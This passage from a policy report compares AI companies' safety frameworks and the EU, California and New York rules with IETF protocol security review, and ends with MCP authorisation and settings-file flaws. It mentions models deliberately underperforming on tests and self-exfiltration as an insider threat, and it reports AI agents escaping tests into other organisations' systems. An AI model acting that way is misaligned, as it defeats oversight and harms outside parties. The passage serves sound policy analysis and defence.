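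Sardar, one of SEAT's six proposers, now worries that people can use it to bypass the panel. A newer draft, aimed at SEAT, has the same title as the old one and shares four of its authors. Sardar argues that the new draft changes the key schedule, which SEAT's charter doesn't allow, and SEAT has no panel of its own. He wants to require the TLS group's agreement before any other group makes substantial changes to TLS. The new draft's authors may well read the charter differently, but the gap exists either way, because the duty to consult the panel applies to one working group rather than to every change to the protocol.

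### What an AI company could borrow

Nobody can yet run ProVerif on a safety framework, because the framework's thresholds depend on words like "significantly" and there is no agreed list of actions a model or its users could take. Sardar himself cautions that formal analysis may not capture misuse or the complications of real deployment, which are most of what a safety framework addresses.

The way analysts write down their goals would also work for AI safety frameworks. Sardar asks for sentences such as "Server Authentication holds unless some key Y or some key Z is leaked." An AI company could write that its tests will detect a dangerous ability unless users are better at drawing it out than the testers were, or unless the model deliberately underperforms. The company couldn't prove this claim, but a reviewer could ask for evidence on each "unless."

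A reviewer could also look for gaps like the one in the Wi-Fi proof. For example, testers might show that a model is below a threshold, and the release team might choose safeguards that are adequate for any model below it. If the company trains the model further between the test and the release, nobody will have tested the model that customers get, even though both teams did their work correctly.

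Some parts of a framework are exact enough for a program to check. Rules about who approves a release, which tests must come first and when a test result expires describe a procedure with a limited number of states. A program could search those states for a path that leads to release without a valid test, though the search wouldn't show whether the test was any good.

A company that set up a panel would have to decide who refers cases to it. The TLS chairs reasoned that ML-KEM was a new component of a kind the protocol already allowed for. A company with a release date to meet could easily reason that its next model is just another version of the last one and never refer it to the panel.

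## What AI companies' safety frameworks say about threats, and how they have been graded

Anthropic and Meta rewrote their safety frameworks in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an older framework in April. Both companies now promise to publish threat analyses of their models, but neither has to wait for an outside reviewer's judgment before releasing a model.

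| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, loss of control |
| Threat modelling | Each Risk Report must describe the threat models and explain how the company chose them | Workshops produce threat scenarios, and the company designs tests from them |
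| Publication | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions | A report for each release, with redactions; details of the scenarios stay secret |
| Outside review | Compulsory in some circumstances | Experts take part "where appropriate" |
| Must review come before release? | No | No |
| Analysis of how the framework itself could fail | None as such; a yearly outside check that the company followed its procedures | None as such; a yearly internal assessment of whether the framework is adequate and followed |

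Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest thing here to the security section of an RFC. For each threat, the company must state what risk remains after its protections, which Rescorla and Korver only advised protocol authors to do. The August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misaligned models as a safety case with eight numbered claims, and Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. A section on limitations covers the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, or notice more often than it thinks that they are being tested. This section analyses how the models and the tests could fail, but not how the policy could.

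Anthropic and Meta chose different lists of risks. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks and says only that it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Meta lists three cyber outcomes but leaves out nuclear weapons for now because the main obstacle to building one is getting the materials. If both had to work from a common list, as IETF authors do, Anthropic would have to give a reason for leaving out cyberattacks.

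### From a ransom attack to a threshold

Meta publishes enough of its method for a reader to follow most of its analysis of one threat. The company starts with outcomes it wants to prevent, works back to events that could cause them, and asks what a model would need to be able to do. Meta includes an outcome only if it has a plausible path that Meta can simulate, is catastrophic, could not be brought about in the same way without general-purpose AI, and would have immediate or irreparable effects.

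Here is the path for one kind of cyberattack:

1. The outcome is that AI makes it much easier or cheaper to carry out an attack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss.
2. In the threat scenario, a model helps someone break into an organisation with ordinary defences, move through its network and, for example, hold its data to ransom.
3. The abilities that would enable this include running an intrusion without setting off alarms, mapping a complex network, writing malware that evades detection, and producing personalised phishing messages in bulk.
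4. Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as "moderate or lower" and doesn't have to run harder tests.
5. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as "high" and can't deploy the model until it has run realistic tests. One example of a result that would confirm the rating is a complete attack on a simulated corporate network that triggers no alarms.
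6. Meta can deploy a high-risk model only with safeguards that bring the risk back down to moderate.

The 75% score is easier to reach than it sounds, because a puzzle counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. If a model solves a puzzle with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. A model that fails 87% of its attempts therefore goes on to the harder tests, so this step is fairly cautious.

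Other steps have gaps. Hacking puzzles don't measure phishing, so a model could write excellent phishing messages and still get a moderate rating for this scenario, though Meta might catch this in its separate assessment of scams. The scenario is about making attacks cheaper or faster, but the tests mainly measure whether the attack succeeds, and Meta says only that it "may" consider cost. A model that carried out the whole attack but set off one alarm would also fall short of Meta's example, even though a real security team might ignore the alarm. Meta's evaluators could use their judgement in all these cases. But anyone can find these gaps by reading the framework, and Meta could have asked outsiders to look for them before adopting it.

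Meta puts numbers on some of the risk it will accept. In its illustration for biological weapons, it requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on the BioTIER test, and at least 40% of the time against typical attempts to bypass its safeguards. A model could meet the lower threshold and still give unsafe answers to 60% of those attempts. That is uncomfortable, but critics can challenge a 40% threshold more easily than the phrase "appropriate safeguards".

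### One threshold, three wordings

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the process has no equivalent of the IETF's last call.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, set a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Readers then pointed out that the wording was unclear, according to the framework's list of updates (Anthropic, 2026). It could mean that AI systems improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of improvement. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, five weeks later.

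The policy now includes an example in which, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so AI development would have to achieve roughly that in one year to count as going twice as fast.

In July, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only kept progress from slowing, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain this year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then fit two years of progress at the slower rate into one, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is sensible, but the decision makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

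The delay in fixing the February wording probably did no harm, but the readers who spotted the ambiguity could have done so before adoption if Anthropic had shown them a draft.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

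The distinction matters for outside review, which Anthropic must get when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outsiders can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic has now concluded that it has met the threshold without attributing this to any released model. The policy's summary of plans for this threshold includes outside review, but according to a footnote, the summary adds nothing to the commitments elsewhere. So it is unclear whether the November announcement makes review compulsory. A failure analysis that traced the consequences of each trigger could have revealed this ambiguity.

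### What the outside reviewers found

Anthropic has let outsiders review its work anyway. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR published its findings on 8 May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. By then, customers had been using Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the argument covered, for months.

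METR also examined the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, though it based this on its expectations for future models.

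These reviews were useful, but METR lacked the IESG's power to hold a document back. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. Anthropic hopes outside reviews will be finished before the board's own review, and may require this later.

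The public also sees much less than the reviewers do. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement of it.

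Other companies have also volunteered for outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the results of a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The study examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has since begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could in principle examine a model before its release, when their advice would be most useful.

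### Sixty-five criteria

The fullest grading of the frameworks came out in December 2025, before Anthropic and Meta rewrote theirs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, then weighted the criteria to produce overall scores. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. For each company and criterion, they quoted the passages that supported the score, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements.

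The criteria come from a 2025 proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under it, a company should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, expressed as the probability and severity of harm, and then pair each warning sign with a required level of protection. For example, if a model can guide a novice through a dangerous experiment, the company's filters must block a stated share of attempts to get that help. If the filters can't reach that level, the company should stop developing or deploying the model until they can.

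Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best answer any of the twelve had given on each criterion.

| Dimension | What the criteria ask | Median | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Does the company look for known and unknown risks, and work out how they lead to harm? | 16% | 47% |
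| Risk analysis and evaluation | Does it define how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it? | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Does it specify protections in advance and check that they work? | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Does it settle who decides and who checks the decision? | 20% | 75% |

The gap between the median and the best scores is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy arrangements that banks and airlines already use. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The best scores on risk analysis reached only 39%, so copying from competitors would help much less there.

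Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. They tended to work from set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is the most relevant result for a threat analysis, since a company can't use a fixed list to find the risks missing from it. Meta's current framework provides for workshops to look for new scenarios and acknowledges that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

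Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold the companies to account.

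The percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on a choice of criteria and weights. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal behind those choices. The graders acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not their quality. A company could presumably raise its score by adding the right paragraphs, as RFC authors could with Whitaker and colleagues' keyword count. But the graders give quotations and reasons, so anyone can check a score, and a company that disagrees can respond to the specific reasons.

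### Weaker promises, and the reasons for them

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat from its commitments.

Meta's April 2026 revision is hard to classify even with a log. The response to a critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a high risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". However, Meta also lowered the thresholds for these responses. The main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and is now whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore reach the thresholds, but Meta has more freedom to develop and release those that do.

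Meta promises to justify changes to the framework, but its log lists these changes without explaining them. Under the new text, Meta has to protect the model from theft at the critical level only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, the corresponding rule for the lower, high-risk level has no such qualification.

Anthropic retreated more prominently. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't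 promise to follow if other companies don't.

The current policy commits Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors in building a highly capable model, or if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic's reason for limiting the commitment is that a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

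Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause regardless of what others did, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But Karnofsky thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and welcomed the new Risk Reports and the move towards outside review. A critic replied in the LessWrong comments that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

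Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, but competition between AI companies was already well known in 2023. A failure analysis of the original policy could have prominently described what would happen if competitors didn't make the same promise. People relying on the promise would then have known how much it depended on other companies.

An earlier change shows a better way to narrow a commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic explained that the weapons scenario behind the standard required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a widely shared way around the safeguards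 than through theft by an employee. Critics can dispute that reasoning, but Anthropic named the attacks it was excluding and explained why, as Rescorla and Korver ask protocol authors to do.

### What companies do with their promises

Grading a company's documents can show what it has promised. Finding out whether it kept those promises requires someone to examine the company from the inside, unless the company admits that it broke them.

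Anthropic made such admissions in 2024, when it reviewed the first year of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had lacked basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that the risk from these lapses was minimal. It began tracking gaps in its tests and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

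*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger admission in the August 2026 Risk Report, that the filters had been missing from these chats for 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. No one could have discovered the missing filters by grading the policy, which promises to maintain them. But the policy also requires each Risk Report to disclose noteworthy departures from the protections described in the previous one, so a written commitment can at least give a company a reason to report its own failures.

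Anthropic has also promised to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will not cover results, so a firm could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without checking whether the filters were on.

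## What laws and AI standards already require

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require the largest AI companies to have a safety framework. The EU also expects something close to a threat analysis of each advanced model. Technical standards for AI are mostly voluntary, and they deal more with attacks on AI systems than with the harm people could do using those systems.

### The analysis the EU expects

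The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced models. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the part on safety (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

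The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Samwald and colleagues state that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

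Suppose a signatory has built a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Before releasing it in the EU, the company has to work through these steps:

1. It lists the risks the model could pose. It has to search broadly, across public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever the search turns up, the list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.
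2. It writes scenarios for each risk. In one, a criminal gang might use the model to find a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run.
3. It traces the path from the model to the harm. The gang would have to get past the model's refusals, find the flaw, write a working attack and reach the hospitals before anyone repaired the software.
4. It tests the model, and its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the gang in the scenario would be.
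5. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin in case the tests read too low or someone gets around the safeguards.
6. It writes all this up in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Step 3, which the Code calls "risk modelling", is threat modelling. According to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's safety text, people often use the two terms interchangeably, but the drafters chose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

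The compulsory list makes it harder to leave out an awkward risk. Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the framework a signatory gives the AI Office has to define measurable levels of ability for all four risks, including at least one level that its model has not reached. A signatory may also go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Unlike Anthropic's promise to delay, this rule doesn't depend on what competitors do, but each signatory writes its own test of what is acceptable.

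The Code also assumes a different attacker from the one in the IETF's guidelines, which assume that the computers at both ends of a connection can be trusted. A signatory must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. The Code counts senior managers, disgruntled staff and AI models as insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The signatory must also consider outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code doesn't name hostile governments, which usually have more resources than that, but a signatory must add any other attackers it expects.

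Two items in the Model Report fit Rescorla and Korver's advice. The company must describe the limitations of its safeguards, and it must set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for release "would no longer hold". For the hospital scenario, it might write that the risk is acceptable unless someone publishes a reliable way around the model's refusals. This is very close to the "unless" clauses that Sardar wants in TLS drafts. If one of the conditions comes true, the company has to update the report. Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update. For its most capable models, the company must generally give the AI Office a new version every six months, twice as often as the yearly threat analysis Tom Jones wanted for web standards.

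The structure is loose because the number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate". A company could write one scenario about hospitals and none about power stations, and a reviewer without a fixed list like the IETF's would have to argue about whether one was enough.

### Who reads it, and when

Signatories must normally also have independent outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators need adequate access, including to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and the Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most tests. A signatory is exempt only if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

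After release, the company must give outside researchers free access to study the model. It usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the Code doesn't require these researchers to assess whether the company's framework would work.

The AI Office receives the framework before the analysis. Suppose a company plans its first release under the Code for 30 September. It must have approved its framework by 16 September, or earlier if it notified the Commission of the model well in advance. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days, so by 23 September. The Model Report, which contains the analysis, isn't due until the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive as late as 21 October, provided the company promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

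A week gives the AI Office time to read a framework but hardly enough to negotiate changes. Neither document needs the AI Office's approval, and the release can go ahead if the office doesn't respond. An IESG member can hold a document with a DISCUSS, but to stop a release the AI Office has to act against a company that is otherwise free to proceed.

The public gets only summaries of the framework and the report, which companies publish when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

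### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. The EU therefore has a reviewer with real power, but most of that power is useful only after something has gone wrong or a company has failed to cooperate.

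The Commission prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", conversations with companies about how to improve their practices. These may well have led companies to rewrite weak analyses, but the conversations are private, so outsiders can't tell.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked companies with the most advanced models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the security questions was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break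 out of.

That question had become urgent over the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about this, but it found them insufficient and demanded more. By 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

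The outcome of the cases may depend on whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned this in October. The Code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If those experts are right, a company could legally skip analyzing its own test environment, where both failures began.

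The Commission has not publicly ruled on whether any company's threat analysis was good enough, so nobody yet knows how much work an "appropriate" scenario involves.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

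The framework must describe the company's approach to a fixed set of topics, including how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures its models against theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover the risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, which amounts to a small failure analysis. But the law doesn't require threat scenarios or an account of how an attacker might defeat the protections, so a company could cover every topic in general terms.

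No agency has to approve the framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company doesn't publish a framework, doesn't follow it, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks. This addresses one weakness of voluntary frameworks, since a company can now be penalized for breaking its promises. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague, with wording such as "We will consider further safeguards" that is very difficult to violate.

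SB 53 also deals with the unexplained retreats that Stelling and colleagues found. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to convince anyone that the justification is good.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce the ban, someone would eventually have had to examine a company's analysis and decide whether the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended text dropped the ban and followed SB 53 closely. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the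 state's Department of Financial Services. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so how it works in practice can't yet be judged. The new office might come to review companies' analyses in depth, but the Act doesn't require companies to wait for its approval before releasing a model.

A company can meet much of what these rules require with a single document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the EU Code, but also on SB 53. Companies that use it for both would in effect apply the EU's more detailed requirements in California too.

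### Bills before the US Congress

Congress had passed none of the federal bills on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. One of them, a 24 September bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A permanent board could build up the expertise to judge a threat analysis. To work like the IESG, it would also need authority from Congress to send back a poor analysis before release, which daily fines alone don't provide.

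### Technical standards

EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, comes closest to requiring a threat model by name. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems and was developed from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Developers and operators must analyse the threats to their systems, and must do so again when they change a system's settings. Their threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and membership inference, in which someone works out whether a particular person's records were in that data. If developers find a threat they can't deal with, they must tell the operators, who can then include it in their own threat models.

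The standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. It covers protecting the AI system, so a model could meet every requirement and still explain nerve agents to a customer.

CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, have been drafting "harmonised" standards on AI risk management and cybersecurity to support the AI Act. Once the Commission accepts such a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. These standards cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, not frontier models as such.

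The Act specifies much of what these standards must cover. Developers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and their security measures must address attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act combines misuse analysis and failure analysis more explicitly than RFC 3552 does. However, developers check their own compliance for most kinds of high-risk system. How demanding the analysis is will depend on the final standards and how companies apply them.

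ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. It requires the organisation to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and consider how its systems could affect people and society. The organisation also has to compare its safeguards with a standard list and justify any it leaves out, much as IETF authors must explain why an attack is out of scope. An outside auditor can refuse to certify an organisation that doesn't do this. But the standard lets the organisation choose its own criteria for risk and doesn't require anyone to try to break its systems. The auditor mainly checks that the organisation has a process and follows it.

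In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on standards for them. Its questions covered attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads, and agents that do harm without any attacker because they pursue the wrong goal. A threat analysis should cover both. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, and its questions don't require anyone to analyse these threats.

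### Who looks for flaws in the rules?

The people who write laws and standards could also analyse how their own rules might fail. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter did some of this in an accompanying statement. They warned that the Act's test for an advanced model, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They wanted regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. They also noted that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to track where AI development was heading. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the statement above the Code, but it isn't part of the Code, and the chairs weren't required to write it.

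A compulsory analysis might also have found smaller flaws, such as one in the exception for models no riskier than one already assessed. To use the exception, a company compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier "safe reference model", and it may ignore minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. If outsiders test a model that scores 60 and the next model scores 61, the company can skip the outside testers, do its own assessment and send the AI Office a report. The second model then appears to qualify as a reference for a third, which scores 62. After ten such steps the score would be 70, and outsiders would have tested only the first model.

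The AI Office could object, since companies are supposed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose and can't use the exception if they have other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen. Still, adding a sentence that requires companies to compare each model with the last one outsiders tested would close the gap.

The Code does require signatories to assess their own frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if something goes badly wrong. Each company must check whether its framework is adequate for the risks its models pose now and over the next year, and whether it has followed the framework. But the company does this assessment itself, after the framework has taken effect, and the Code doesn't list the result among the documents that go automatically to the AI Office. Before adoption, the company only has to justify its thresholds and the points at which it runs tests. It can justify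 a threshold without considering how a team with a deadline might stay just below it.

National standards organisations vote on whether to approve ETSI's European standards and ISO's international ones, and the Commission checks a harmonised standard before giving it legal effect. ETSI has also published a method for analysing threats and vulnerabilities that its committees can use on the technology they are standardising, and ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. But none of these bodies seems to require each standard to include a section on how it could fail. National delegations can raise problems they spot, but they won't have a list of known weaknesses in the draft to start from.

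| Instrument | Mandatory? | Structured? | Adversarial? | Can an outsider send it back first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Yes: four compulsory risks and set contents for reports | Yes for models, not for the framework | No: the AI Office can act, but a release needn't wait |
| SB 53 | Yes, for the largest developers | Partly: set topics | Not required | No |
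| RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Partly: set topics | Not required | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Partly: names some attacks | Yes, for attacks on the system | No |
| European harmonised standards | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Partly: the Act sets the topics | Partly: attacks and foreseeable misuse | Rarely: most developers check themselves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Yes: a set process | Not required | An auditor can refuse a certificate |
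| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary | Not settled | Asks about attacks | No |

The largest gap is that no law or standard requires a company, before its safety framework takes effect, to show someone with the power to reject it how the framework could fail.

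## Failures in deployed AI protocols and models

Anthropic released MCP, the standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, in November 2024 without needing outside approval. If someone asks an assistant to find a free afternoon and email the dentist, the assistant needs access to a calendar and an email account. It connects to each through an MCP server, a small program that lists what the tool can do and carries out the assistant's requests.

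OpenAI added support for MCP across its products in March 2025. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential servers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body it had founded with OpenAI, Google and others.

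### Authorisation that few servers got right

The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server to check what a user was allowed to access. In March 2025, Anthropic added an optional one based on OAuth, the IETF's system for giving limited access to an account.

Someone normally has to register an app with a service by hand before the app can use OAuth. This is impractical for an AI agent that might connect to a new tool every hour, so the Model Context Protocol (MCP) relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets apps register with a server automatically. Without adequate checks, malicious apps can register too. For example, if the server accepts any redirect address, an attacker can register an app under a trustworthy-sounding name and have users' login codes sent to an address he controls.

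Many MCP server developers lacked the expertise to handle this. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and co-authors, who tested remote servers that used authorisation and found a flaw in client registration in 96.6% of them. Some of the flaws let attackers intercept login codes. The figure doesn't measure how many servers were broken into, and it excludes servers with no authorisation.

In November 2025 MCP switched to a new method, in which an app publishes its details at a web address and the server looks them up there. The maintainers kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would keep working, as engineers did when they repaired old internet protocols. A server that still accepts the old method can have the same flaws as before.

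A compulsory security section might not have helped much here. The IETF's 2015 standard for Dynamic Client Registration already had one, and OAuth had a long threat model. MCP's designers took components that specialists had analysed and gave them to non-specialists. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask who would set up the registration and whether they knew how.

### The settings file

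Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. To start one, the assistant's application reads a command from a settings file and passes it to the operating system, which runs it. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security called this a vulnerability, because anyone who can influence the settings may be able to run any program. The mechanism is part of MCP's official toolkits, so every server built with them inherits it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* puts its reach at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers, though an attacker would still need a way to change the settings on each machine.

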